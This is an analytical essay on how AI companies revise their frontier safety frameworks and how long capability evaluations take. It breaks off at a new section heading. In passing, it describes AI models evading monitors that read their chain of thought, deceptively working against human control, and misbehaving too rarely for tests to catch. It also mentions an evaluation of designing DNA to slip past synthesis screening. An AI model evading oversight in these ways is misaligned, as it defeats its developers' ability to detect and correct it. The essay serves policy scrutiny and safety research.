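### Versions 3.2 and 3.4: who sees the evidence, and when

Version 3.2 partly fixed that problem, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust can use its new powers even when neither condition applies. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company, and they receive a version of the report with few or no redactions. In a public review, they assess Anthropic's reasoning, explain where they disagree, and judge whether the company was right to withhold what it did. Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days.

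These powers would make it much harder for Anthropic to avoid scrutiny if the trust used them. But the trust doesn't have to request a review, and it can ask for a private one.

Version 3.4 changed what a Risk Report has to cover. Each report now has a coverage date, which can fall up to 30 days before publication, and Anthropic doesn't have to include anything that happened later. The company wanted its reports to be thorough without adding last-minute developments. The change is sensible, but it allows a longer delay before a report covers a new model. If Anthropic deploys a model the day after the coverage date and publishes the next report six months after the current one, the model can go almost seven months without appearing in a Risk Report.

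A separate rule requires Anthropic to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, from misalignment or automated research, than any model it has already analyzed in public. If Anthropic is slow to make that determination, the analysis is delayed too. For a public model significantly more capable than its predecessors, the analysis is due when Anthropic deploys it.

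Version 3.4 also reduced the number of employees entitled to read a full Risk Report. Previously, all staff with regular clearance could see the unredacted text. Now Anthropic must show it to at least 200 people, and the rest get a version with minimal redactions. The company cited its growth and the sensitivity of some material. Employees who have read the full report can object if the public version is misleading, so this change slightly weakens an internal check. A new duty to disclose redactions changed little in practice because Anthropic had already disclosed them in its previous report.

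### Should a safety policy change this often?

Anthropic presented the policy as provisional from the start. The 2023 announcement, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, called the commitments "our current best guess, and an early iteration that we will build on". Anthropic's models were essentially chat programs at the time, but by version 3.0, as the company pointed out, they could browse the web, run code and operate computers. These abilities brought new risks that an unchanged policy would have missed.

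Karnofsky also argues that a fixed commitment can direct effort to the wrong place. To meet the ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic concentrated on a few measures, especially limits on how much data could leave its systems, which make a model's weights harder to steal. He thought those limits were a reasonable bet, but he worried that focusing on them had led the company to underinvest in the many small, unglamorous improvements that protect against a wider range of attacks.

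Karnofsky was more troubled by the old policy's effect on Anthropic's judgment. The policy would have required a pause or slowdown if the company had declared that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds for weapons or AI research. He said this created enormous pressure to find that models were below the thresholds. He doesn't think the pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions, but he was not a neutral observer. If he is right about the pressure, a very strict policy can increase the detection lag by making the company reluctant to recognize a capability.

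One objection is that Anthropic tends to weaken its commitments shortly before they would start to bind. Just before ASL-3 took effect, it dropped the requirement to define ASL-4 tests and narrowed its security standard. Version 3.0 fits the same pattern, since it removed the commitment to have the required protections ready when models reach the next thresholds. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching those thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the protections ready by then without pausing development, possibly for years, or slowing it about as much.

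In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz concluded that the company was left with "almost no meaningful commitments at all" about releasing models. He observed that Anthropic promises to make a good argument for its decisions and then decides for itself what counts as one. The soft commitments he still thought important were the Risk Reports, the Roadmap and the points at which executives, the board or the trust could block a big advance in capabilities.

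Critics also disagree with Anthropic about what it had promised. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on the 2023 announcement called the company's presentation misleading, arguing that the policy never strictly required a pause and that Anthropic was unlikely to make one. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* there, a reader quoted an earlier explanation of such policies, under which developers would delay a model "if needed" to get safeguards ready. The reader found it odd to interpret this as a promise to delay only if other companies did too.

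Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding promise and is responsible for doing so, but he argues that a unilateral pause was never a core goal. He had expected the policies to work mainly because a company would be embarrassed to miss a standard it had publicly set for itself.

He also defends the timing. Anthropic could have kept the old text and used the escape clause later, but he thought other companies would then learn that they could scrap such commitments as soon as they became inconvenient. Until Anthropic used the clause, its staff would have had two incompatible plans, one in the policy and a more realistic one for their daily work.

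Williams and Freund reacted badly to version 3.0 at first but became more positive after studying it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred an honest policy to one the company wouldn't follow. They also noted that Anthropic hadn't lowered any existing safeguard. But they thought the company could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval for deploying models above a certain capability level. They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments but not the added transparency.

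The critics are right that Anthropic restructured the policy before it reached the higher levels, as the company said in its announcement. Karnofsky is probably right that an early, explained change does less damage than a last-minute one. But people wanted a binding commitment so that they could predict what Anthropic would do when safety became expensive, and an early change takes that away too. The safeguards Anthropic already runs are now better evidence of its future behavior than its written policy on thresholds it hasn't reached.

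Karnofsky's other claim is easier to test. He thinks Anthropic will achieve more with ambitious but realistic goals than with requirements it can't meet. He called this an open question in February, and the Frontier Safety Roadmap provides the first evidence.

### The Roadmap: changing plans without a new version

The Roadmap is a public list of safety goals, most of them with target dates. Version 3.0 required Anthropic to maintain one, but the goals are on a separate web page. The board must approve any change to the policy, but the policy requires Anthropic only to share the Roadmap with the board, the trust and all full-time employees, and to publish a redacted version.

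The goals aren't binding, but Anthropic says it will try not to make them less ambitious simply because it can't achieve them. It logs each change and keeps the original wording of old goals in *Previous goals* (2026), so outsiders can compare what it planned with what it did.

Anthropic (2026) logged twelve updates to the Roadmap on six dates between April 2 and October 19. Only two of those dates coincided with a new version of the policy. The table shows the status of the Roadmap's earlier goals after the October update.

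| Goal | Original target | Status on October 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Report on keeping customer data for safety purposes | April 1, 2026 | Finished March 29; no follow-up goal |
| Start experimental security projects | April 1, 2026 | Two begun by April 2 and broadly finished by September 30 |
| Publish proposals for policymakers | July 1, 2026 | Finished by July 8; two new policy goals added in October |
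| Check that Claude's training and behavior fit its constitution | October 1, 2026 | Retired |
| Automate the search for jailbreaks | January 1, 2027 | Finished October 6 |
| Automate investigations of attacks | January 1, 2027 | Open |
| Record and analyze all critical AI development work | January 1, 2027 | Open |
| Improve security across the company | July 1, 2027 | Open, with a wider scope |

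The jailbreak goal is the best evidence for Karnofsky's theory. Anthropic had only moderate confidence that it could build a system as good at finding jailbreaks as all the participants in its bug bounty program, which pays outsiders to find them. The goal was specific enough that a failure would have been clear. Anthropic tested the system on eight questions against three generations of its biological weapons classifiers. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties ran for weeks or months.

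One of Anthropic's experimental security projects was a small prototype of its main systems under extreme security, with isolated networks and physical protections. In May, Anthropic postponed the first phase from May 15 to September 30 because it wanted the same people to work on security across the company. Early discussions had also led it to doubt that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years.

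By October, the company had built prototype environments to find out how much productivity it would lose, and had started putting some of the controls into production. It had done less on physical security than planned. The company said it had "broadly achieved" the goal, which seems fair if physical security was a minor part of the project.

The second project was a prototype that checks whether an output came from a particular set of model weights, which would make it easier to catch an attacker who secretly altered a model. Anthropic completed the prototype and now signs all model outputs in its internal traffic. This signing has exposed one rare, harmless fault.

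Anthropic's decision to retire the constitution goal is more questionable. The constitution is the company's published account of how Claude should behave. Under the goal, Anthropic would regularly check a sample of training data for conflicts with the constitution and thoroughly look for flaws in its own arguments that its models are aligned. It stopped running the data checks routinely because they found nothing that its existing reviews had missed, which is a good reason. But the company also admitted that it had tested its alignment arguments less extensively than it intended, and it retired the whole goal 18 days after the target date.

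Anthropic still promises to keep the public constitution up to date and says it will publish more about its thinking. But the Roadmap has had no dated goal for alignment since October 19, although the policy requires it to describe concrete plans for security, alignment, safeguards and policy.

Postponing one of these goals or dropping another would have required board approval and a new version number if the goals had been part of the policy text, but each change took only a paragraph in the Roadmap. Mowshowitz suspected that Anthropic keeps the goals outside the policy because they "get updated a lot". Keeping them separate is a reasonable way to manage projects whose difficulty nobody knows in advance, and the log gives outsiders more detail about Anthropic's plans than the old policy did. However, it also lets Anthropic change its main plans for future safeguards without affecting any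 measure based on policy versions.

The same October update added broader security goals, including the physical protection of data centers, and two policy goals. By December 15, Anthropic aims to publish a proposal on how governments can support independent evaluators who work inside AI companies. By January 15, 2027, it aims to publish options for governments to control the pace of AI development, or explain why it decided not to. Anthropic had finished its previous policy goal in early July, so the Roadmap had gone 103 days without an unfinished policy goal.

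Other changes appear in neither the policy nor the Roadmap's goals. Anthropic has begun working with evaluators who have access similar to an employee's. In November, Amodei announced further voluntary steps toward the legislation he was proposing, "steps which we hope to formalize over time". By December 5, none of them had led to a new version of the policy.

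## The frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies, version by version

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have revised their frameworks much less often than Anthropic. OpenAI has replaced its Preparedness Framework once since 2023, changing most of the rules at once, and it announced a second rewrite in August 2026. Google DeepMind has published three revisions, roughly seven to nine months apart. The table uses the same codes as the one for Anthropic.

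| Framework | Date | Days since the last | Main change | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (beta) | December 18, 2023 | – | First version, with four risk levels | Baseline |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | April 15, 2025 | 484 | Two levels; no persuasion category; safeguards against misaligned models | Tighter and looser |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | May 28, 2026 | Separate document | Legal requirements; manipulation and loss of control | Tighter and procedural |
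| Google DeepMind 1.0 | May 17, 2024 | – | First version, built on Critical Capability Levels | Baseline |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 | February 4, 2025 | 263 | Recommended security for each level; deceptive models | Tighter |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 | September 22, 2025 | 230 | Level for harmful manipulation | Tighter |
| Google DeepMind 3.1 | April 17, 2026 | 207 | Tracked Capability Levels; higher security standard | Tighter |

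The codes for Google DeepMind reflect the main additions in each version. A clause-by-clause comparison might also show that some duties became weaker, as it does for OpenAI.

### What OpenAI changed in 2025

OpenAI (2023) called its first Preparedness Framework "a living document" and labeled it a beta. The beta stayed in place for 484 days. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, the time horizon of the best models grew about 13-fold in that period. Some of the twelve entries in version 2's change log strengthen the framework, and others weaken it.

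| Subject | Beta, 2023 | Version 2, 2025 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to test | At least once per doubling of effective training compute | Before any deployment that could plausibly reach a new threshold; during development if forecasts justify it | Looser for models in training |
| Outside checks | Independent auditors check the results | Outside tests if OpenAI thinks a deployment warrants them and they are feasible | Looser |
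| Proof that misuse safeguards work | Repeat the capability tests with safeguards on | Assess each safeguard separately, for example by attacking it | Tighter |
| Misaligned models | One sentence, about Critical models | Safeguards before large-scale internal use of models with High cyber ability | Tighter |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked | Research only | Looser |
| Persuasion | Tracked | Outside the framework | Looser |

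The testing rule probably matters most for detection lag. According to *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a commentary on the beta, OpenAI was to test for dangerous capabilities each time effective training compute doubled, whether or not it planned to release the model. Effective training compute is the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in training methods. In version 2, OpenAI tied testing mainly to deployment. It will test at a checkpoint during development only if its own forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release. If the forecasts are too low, OpenAI may not discover a dangerous ability until the model is nearly finished.

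Under Version 2 of its framework, OpenAI must test an AI agent that it uses only internally if the agent substantially extends the frontier of capability. It must also retest an existing model after a big change in how people can use it, such as a release of its weights.

The weaker rule on outside checks may have changed little in practice. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes the new wording as less demanding but more honest, because OpenAI had ignored its earlier commitment to independent audits. It says OpenAI had also ignored a promise to test versions of its models that it had trained specifically for misuse. Anthropic also dropped a commitment it had failed to meet, its sixfold safety buffer, but it had found that it didn't know how to measure the buffer. OpenAI's promise of an audit didn't depend on solving such a scientific problem.

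OpenAI improved how it checks safeguards against misuse. Under the beta, it would rerun its capability tests on the safeguarded model to see whether the scores had fallen. A model that refuses direct questions will do badly on such a test, even if an attacker could get the answers with a jailbreak. In version 2, OpenAI called this approach "flawed" and replaced it with separate evidence for each safeguard, such as how much effort expert attackers need to get past it.

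OpenAI also took misalignment, the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions, much more seriously. Version 2 lists several ways to argue that a misaligned model couldn't cause severe harm. OpenAI might show that the model can't act autonomously, that it follows instructions reliably, that monitors would catch it, or that it lacks the necessary access. The commentary welcomed the attention to internal use but found the standards of proof poor. Past behavior and tests could count as evidence that a model is aligned, although a model trying to subvert its safeguards might misbehave too rarely for any test to catch.

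Version 2 is also unclear about how much safety it requires. In its announcement, OpenAI promised "stronger requirements" for what counts as sufficiently minimizing a risk, but the framework gives no number or level of confidence for "sufficiently". One commentator pointed out that a safeguard that sufficiently minimizes risk would be adequate by definition, at any level of danger. The thresholds are similarly vague. A model reaches the High level for biology if it gives meaningful help to novices, but OpenAI doesn't specify whether it must help nearly all novices or one in ten thousand.

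OpenAI removed the Low and Medium levels because they had played no operational part in its work, which is fair, since neither level stopped a release. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz objected that the lower levels helped people think about how dangerous different models were, because they formed a scale from no danger to Critical. They also gave outsiders a dated sign that a capability was growing when a model moved from Low to Medium. Under version 2, OpenAI can report models as below High for years, and readers would have to work out from individual test scores how close they have come to it.

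The two commentators disagreed about another deletion, the beta's category for "unknown unknowns", meaning severe risks nobody had yet identified. Mowshowitz thought the whole point was to cover threats before anyone could name them. The other commentator said the category had never made sense and that OpenAI had ignored it. Both may be right, because a company can assign people to look for new dangers even though it can't test for one it hasn't imagined.

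OpenAI released its o3 model one day after it published version 2, and described it in the system card as its first launch under the new version. Outsiders therefore had one day to compare the new rules with the old ones before the launch. OpenAI must have done much of the testing while the beta was still its public policy.

### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

In version 2, OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

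- plausible: someone can describe how the capability would lead to severe harm;
- measurable: tests can closely track the potential for that harm;
- severe: the harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars;
- net new: nobody could do the same thing, at that scale or cost, with the tools available in 2021;
- instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or nobody could prevent it from following.

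OpenAI said that persuasion doesn't fit these criteria, without saying which ones it fails. It most likely fails the last one, because propaganda usually works slowly and other people can respond to it. It may also fail the severity criterion. OpenAI also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and mentioned its support for state laws in Florida and California on tracing the origin of AI-generated content.

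The commentary on the rewrite agreed with the removal. It expressed some concern about models that manipulate or deceive people, and less about models that change people's views, which were OpenAI's original focus. The new framework partly covers manipulation and deception elsewhere, because OpenAI studies whether models can undermine their own safeguards, including by deception.

There are two good reasons to think OpenAI went too far. First, a manipulation campaign that changed the result of an election could be very hard to reverse, even if it took months to work, so the last criterion doesn't clearly exclude it. Second, OpenAI has to test tracked capabilities for each major deployment and publish what it tested, and the removal ended that duty for persuasion. Without it, outsiders may have no consistent series of results showing how persuasive OpenAI's models have become, and they would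 struggle to tell when evidence of a dangerous ability first appeared.

OpenAI could have moved persuasion into the Research Categories that Version 2 introduced, instead of dropping it. These categories cover abilities that don't meet the five criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. OpenAI promised to develop threat models and better tests for them, and to publish summaries where feasible. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons into this group, partly because it couldn't fully study them without classified information. The case for not requiring safeguards against persuasion was reasonable, but it didn't justify dropping the research commitment as well.

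Google DeepMind did the opposite 160 days later, adding a threshold for harmful manipulation in version 3.0 of its framework. In May 2026 OpenAI brought the subject back in its second framework, though in a much weaker form.

### The Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers the company's legal duties, while its Preparedness Framework also includes practices that go beyond the law. The two overlap but set different thresholds for severe harm. The risks in the Frontier Governance Framework include a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. The Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses.

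The lower figures didn't lead to lower thresholds for weapons or cyberattacks. The new framework sorts most capabilities into three tiers. For biological and chemical weapons, the second and third tiers repeat the 2025 High and Critical thresholds almost word for word. For cyberattacks, the third tier repeats the Critical threshold just as closely. A model below High for biology under the 2025 text wouldn't move into a more serious category under the new one.

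The bigger additions concern manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI describes manipulation as "the strategic distortion of human behavior", including influence operations and election interference. But it calls its approach exploratory, defines no tiers, and says that monitoring after release will often work better than testing beforehand. An OpenAI framework therefore covers persuasion again, but it sets no capability threshold, so no test result would automatically require a response.

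OpenAI defined tiers for loss of control. A second-tier model can do complex, sustained work about as well as a human expert and can reliably avoid detection, even when monitors read its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers). At the third tier, monitoring can't reliably show whether the model is evading human control. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI treated deception and the undermining of safeguards as subjects for research. Defining tiers is progress, although OpenAI says most of them may change substantially.

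The tiers also have less force than the thresholds in the older framework, which tied particular safeguards to each threshold. In the newer framework, OpenAI makes a general promise not to deploy a model until the remaining risk is acceptable. The newer framework has no equivalent of the older rule that a Critical model can require a halt to development. It applies mainly to released models, and covers internal use only in some cases where a model might get around oversight. The Preparedness Framework was therefore more important for a model still in training, such as Astra in August 2026.

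The newer document, OpenAI's legal framework, has better rules for its own revision. OpenAI must assess it at least once every 12 months and publish a log of any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. The Preparedness Framework calls for a yearly review and possibly an update, but sets no deadline for explaining changes. Because the legal framework is supposed to match the company's current practices, a rewrite of the Preparedness Framework should lead to changes in the legal framework too. The legal framework's change log may then be the easiest place to see what OpenAI altered.

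### The rewrite that OpenAI announced in August 2026

OpenAI's yearly review was due by April 15, 2026. No new version followed, and when OpenAI introduced the governance framework six weeks later, it said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. OpenAI may still have met the deadline, because the rule required it only to review the text. But in version 2, OpenAI had also said it expected to update the framework again before any model reached a Critical threshold. On September 1, OpenAI declared that Astra had reached one, and the announcement still linked to the version from April 2025.

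Under the 2025 text, OpenAI was to "halt further development" if a model reached Critical before the company had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused only the Astra work that didn't yet meet stronger security requirements. By August 18, some training and testing had met them, but a significant number of other tasks remained on hold.

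Whether this satisfied the rule depends on what "specified" means. OpenAI can argue that it set the requirements in August, before it had firmly concluded that Astra was Critical, and that work meeting them could continue. The framework doesn't require them to appear in its own text. However, a promise to stop until a standard exists is much weaker if the company can write the standard during the emergency and decide on its own that it has complied. OpenAI's reading is defensible, but outsiders in 2025 could reasonably have expected a published standard first.

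In its August 18 post, OpenAI said it would "evolve" the framework to bring together its safeguards for training and deployment. It planned to involve outside organizations but gave no date. Axios reported that most of the framework's text dated back to 2023. That understates how much the framework changed in 2025, though the idea of a Critical threshold does come from the 2023 beta.

It isn't clear who was working on the rewrite. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputed this, saying the team remained. If the report was right, OpenAI reorganized the people who knew the framework best just before it had to replace that framework, which could easily have slowed the rewrite.

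The best indication of what the new text may contain is *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on September 28. In it, OpenAI proposed that companies should have to prepare structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, each document would be a safety case, a complete argument, based on evidence, that the risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an aspiration, but it offered initial guidelines that its unfinished framework would codify, covering technical safeguards, operations and investigations of misaligned behavior.

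If OpenAI makes that documentation mandatory, it will partly reverse the change to its testing rule. The beta linked tests to the growth of training compute, and version 2 linked them mainly to deployment. Requiring documentation for each frontier training run would make training the trigger again. The requirement would also apply before anyone had shown that a model was dangerous, so taking a long time to determine the danger would delay safeguards less.

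OpenAI hadn't published the new framework by mid-November, as far as its announcements show. Posts on its *Safety* page from October 7 to November 9 include an updated Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, and a system for tracking and stopping AI workloads, but no new Preparedness Framework. On November 18, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards during research, internal use and public release, but didn't announce a new version either.

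By that date, version 2 was 582 days old. At METR's doubling time, the time horizon of the best models grows about 22-fold in that time. The text lag for OpenAI's missing standard was at least 103 days, counting from August 7, when the company couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical. OpenAI acted much faster than that on safeguards, but it described them in a series of posts. Readers have to piece together what the company now requires of a Critical model from at least four of these posts, none of which has a version number or lists what it replaces.

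### Google DeepMind's shorter, steadier cycle

Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels. A model at one of these levels could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigation measures. The first version of the framework covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. Version 2.0 added a recommended security level for each threshold and an approach to deceptive alignment, in which a model deliberately works against human control.

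The manipulation level in version 3.0 covers models that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, on a scale that would cause severe harm. This is narrower than persuasion in general, so a chatbot slightly better than a human at winning arguments wouldn't reach it. The narrower scope makes the threshold easier to defend than a broad persuasion category, and it suggests that OpenAI could have narrowed its own category when it decided the category was too wide.

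Version 3.1 introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which come before the Critical ones, and set a higher security standard. An earlier level gives the company a reason to act while a capability is still developing. Suppose a model reaches the earlier level in January and its successor reaches the Critical level in July. The company then has six months to prepare safeguards, and if it publishes the first finding, outsiders have a warning with a known date. OpenAI's old Medium level could have served the same purpose if OpenAI had attached any duties to it.

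The new levels give more warning the further they are below the Critical levels. A distance that took a year to cross in 2024 could take far less time now, so Google DeepMind may have to widen it as progress speeds up. If one model passes a new level and the corresponding Critical level at once, the new level gives no warning.

As of July 29, 2026, the latest version on Google DeepMind's list was 3.1. The three completed intervals between versions shortened from 263 days to 230 and then 207. At a constant doubling time of 131 days, the time horizon grows about 4-fold over the first interval and 3-fold over the last. Google DeepMind's revisions therefore slightly outpaced this measure of progress, and each added something substantial.

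### The other nine companies

Among the other companies, Naver and Magic published their frameworks in mid-2024. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI followed in February 2025, around the time of an AI summit in Paris. xAI labeled its first version a draft and replaced it that August. METR's comparison covers the frameworks' contents but not their histories, so it doesn't show how many of the others have been revised.

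An old framework is a bigger problem for some of these companies than for others. xAI and Magic base their frameworks on benchmark scores, so they probably have to revise the text once their models saturate a test. Microsoft and Amazon could keep their written descriptions of dangerous abilities for longer and update only the tests. Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA define no levels of dangerous ability, so better models don't trigger new protections under their frameworks unless a revision adds a threshold.

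A company whose models are well behind the best can also wait longer before its framework needs revising. If its best model in 2026 is no more dangerous than the leading models of early 2025, a framework from that time may still fit. A framework's age should therefore be compared with the progress of the company's own models, because a single industry-wide measure would make companies with weaker models look more negligent than they are.

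METR's list contains no Chinese company. The nearest Chinese equivalent is probably the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025. It is a general model for developers to follow rather than a company's promise about its own products.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the text of each company's framework against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in fields such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The scores measure how good the frameworks are, which even a complete set of version histories wouldn't show. Applying the same criteria to successive versions would show whether a company's revisions had improved its framework.

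### Regular revisions and the wait for the next one

The number of revisions can be misleading even as a measure of speed, because their spacing matters too. Suppose new capabilities appear at random times. A capability is more likely to appear during a long interval between versions than during a short one, and on average it then has to wait half of that interval for the next revision. If the intervals are L₁, L₂ and so on, the average wait is

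W = (L₁² + L₂² + …) / (2 × (L₁ + L₂ + …))

A new capability would have waited an average of 118 days for the next revision of Google DeepMind's framework, based on three completed intervals, and 132 days for the next revision of Anthropic's, based on eight. Anthropic's average is slightly longer, even though it published more than twice as many revisions, because four of its eight came within five months of each other. If Anthropic had spaced them evenly, the average wait would have been 64 days.

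OpenAI's average interval between framework versions is at least 269 days, treating the current interval as ending on November 18. In that time, the time horizon of the best models grows about 4.1-fold, compared with 1.9-fold in Google DeepMind's 118 days.

These figures measure the wait for any revision, even one unrelated to the new capability, so the wait for a revision that addresses the capability will usually be longer. They also don't account for early revisions. Anthropic and OpenAI can both revise early in response to events, and OpenAI started its current rewrite because of what its models had done. A fixed schedule is most useful for gradual changes that never cause an emergency, such as a benchmark slowly becoming too easy.

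Another advantage of regular revisions is that outsiders can follow them. OpenAI's 2025 rewrite improved how safeguards are checked, but it also weakened promises on audits and removed persuasion as a risk category. Anyone who supported the first change but opposed the others had to respond to all three at once, after OpenAI had already adopted them. Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold was much easier to notice and judge because it was one of a few main changes in its version.

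Large revisions are sometimes necessary. OpenAI had confused a safe model with one that merely refuses test questions, and it couldn't easily have fixed this by changing one sentence because the error affected how the whole framework connected tests to safeguards. The new rules for training may require a similar rebuilding. But OpenAI could publish its current requirements for Critical models as a short interim version while it works on the rest. It has already described many of them in public, so it would mostly need to collect them in one place and commit to them.

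## How long it takes to build, run and replace the evaluations

A company may have a good excuse for responding late to a dangerous capability, because it first had to find out what its model could do. Staff have to design the tests, run them and agree on what the results mean. Some of that work takes two hours and some takes most of a year, so it excuses some delays much better than others.

### From a threat to a result

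An evaluation begins with a threat model, a description of who might use an AI to cause harm and how. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model reserved for vetted users, includes two threat models for chemical and biological weapons. One matches the policy's threshold for known weapons, and the other matches its threshold for novel weapons.

Testers can't ask people to build weapons, so they look for safer tasks that require some of the same skills. To study the danger of new weapons, Anthropic worked with Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company. In one test, the model receives RNA sequences, each with a score from an unnamed laboratory measurement. It then predicts the scores of other sequences and designs new ones to score as high as possible. Dyno has never published the sequences, so the model can't have memorized the answers. Anthropic treats a strong result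 as necessary but not sufficient to show that a model can design new biological sequences, which is itself only one step toward a weapon.

A model's score is hard to interpret until the testers know how well people do on the same task. Dyno has given the RNA task to 57 people since 2018, all from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology, and told them to spend no more than two or three hours on it. So Anthropic could use a comparison group that had taken years to assemble. A lab that invents its own task has to recruit people first. Anthropic has no human results for its other Dyno test, which concerns the protein shells of viruses used in gene therapy, and compares the model with a specialized protein model instead.

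The testers also have to get the model's best performance, which they call elicitation. A model that refuses to answer looks less capable than it is, so Anthropic ran many of its biology tests on an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 that hadn't been trained to refuse harmful requests. Even that version sometimes refused or underperformed. Anthropic also suspects that this version reasoned somewhat worse than the finished model on open-ended problems, which made the company a little less confident in its conclusions.

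Running an automated test is quick by comparison. Mythos 5.1 made eight attempts at the RNA task, each with up to two hours of tool use. When Anthropic gave it 24 hours and eight graded reports from an older model's attempts, it did better on every measure. The two-hour score therefore probably understates what a user could get from the model with more time.

Automatic scoring is fast but can be wrong. One of Anthropic's tests checks whether a model can design DNA fragments that would get past the security screening at companies that make DNA to order. Anthropic says the scoring may reject approaches that would work and accept some that wouldn't, and it plans to retire the test.

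Experts can catch such errors, but they often disagree. Two chemistry experts thought Mythos 5.1 was about as helpful as a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0 on a scale from 0 to 4. In a separate exercise, five teams, each with a biologist and an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan a defense against an imaginary crop disease. The graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from plant disease specialists, which suggests the model made up for much of the expertise the other biologists lacked.

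### Testing as often as the models change

Anthropic finished a round of tests three days late in 2024, and then gave up its three-month schedule to avoid rushed elicitation. Even with the extra days, some tests had not used best-of-N sampling, a basic technique in which the tester lets the model try several times and keeps the best answer.

In version 2.0 of its safety framework, Anthropic moved to a full assessment whenever effective compute had grown fourfold or six months' worth of other improvements had built up. This gave its teams more time to improve the tests but also let models change more between rounds.

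The same version replaced prespecified tests with an argued case. This removed board approval from the testing cycle, so it probably saved time. Anthropic also thought fixed tests could miss new dangers or indicate danger too early. But without them, outsiders could no longer tell in advance which score would be too high.

Releases have since returned to nearly their old pace. Anthropic published system cards for Mythos Preview in April 2026, Mythos 5 in June, Mythos 5.1 on September 1 and Mythos 5.2 in November, so its teams were again testing a leading model every two or three months. Anthropic saves some time by skipping slow methods, such as trials with human participants, for some models that don't advance the capability frontier.

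### A trial with 153 novices

None of the automated tests can show whether a novice could do the physical work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this directly by giving 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between June 26 and August 22, 2025. Of these, 77 randomly chosen participants could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked.

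Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and a list of materials that included some they didn't need. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

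Only four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three. Among AI users, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others. This difference fell just short of statistical significance overall but was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions. A larger share of AI users reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

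The trial made it unlikely that AI gives novices a very large benefit, but it was too small to provide much evidence about a moderate one. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, which would have required about 75 people per group. Because so few people succeeded, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A 90% chance would have required about 440 people per group by the standard formula, nearly six times as many as took part.

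The trial was also slow. The paper is dated February 18, 2026, which is 180 days after the last session, and by then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6. Participants had started with models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3. They had GPT-5 for only the last twelve sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, partly because models and people's skill with them keep improving.

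Evaluators can get results from an automated test within a day or two of receiving a new model, and they can give every model the same tasks. This makes automated tests good for showing whether one model is more capable than the last. But these tests usually rely on the assumption that the person asking can use the answer. In the trial, models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, and people who used AI more did no better at growing cells.

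Some studies with people fit into a release schedule. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview included two trials of how much the model helps people with biology. A long laboratory trial is probably most useful as a check on the quick tests. If novices gained little from models with a certain benchmark score, the benchmark can show how far newer models have passed that score, unless they have reached the top of the scale.

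### When a test becomes too easy

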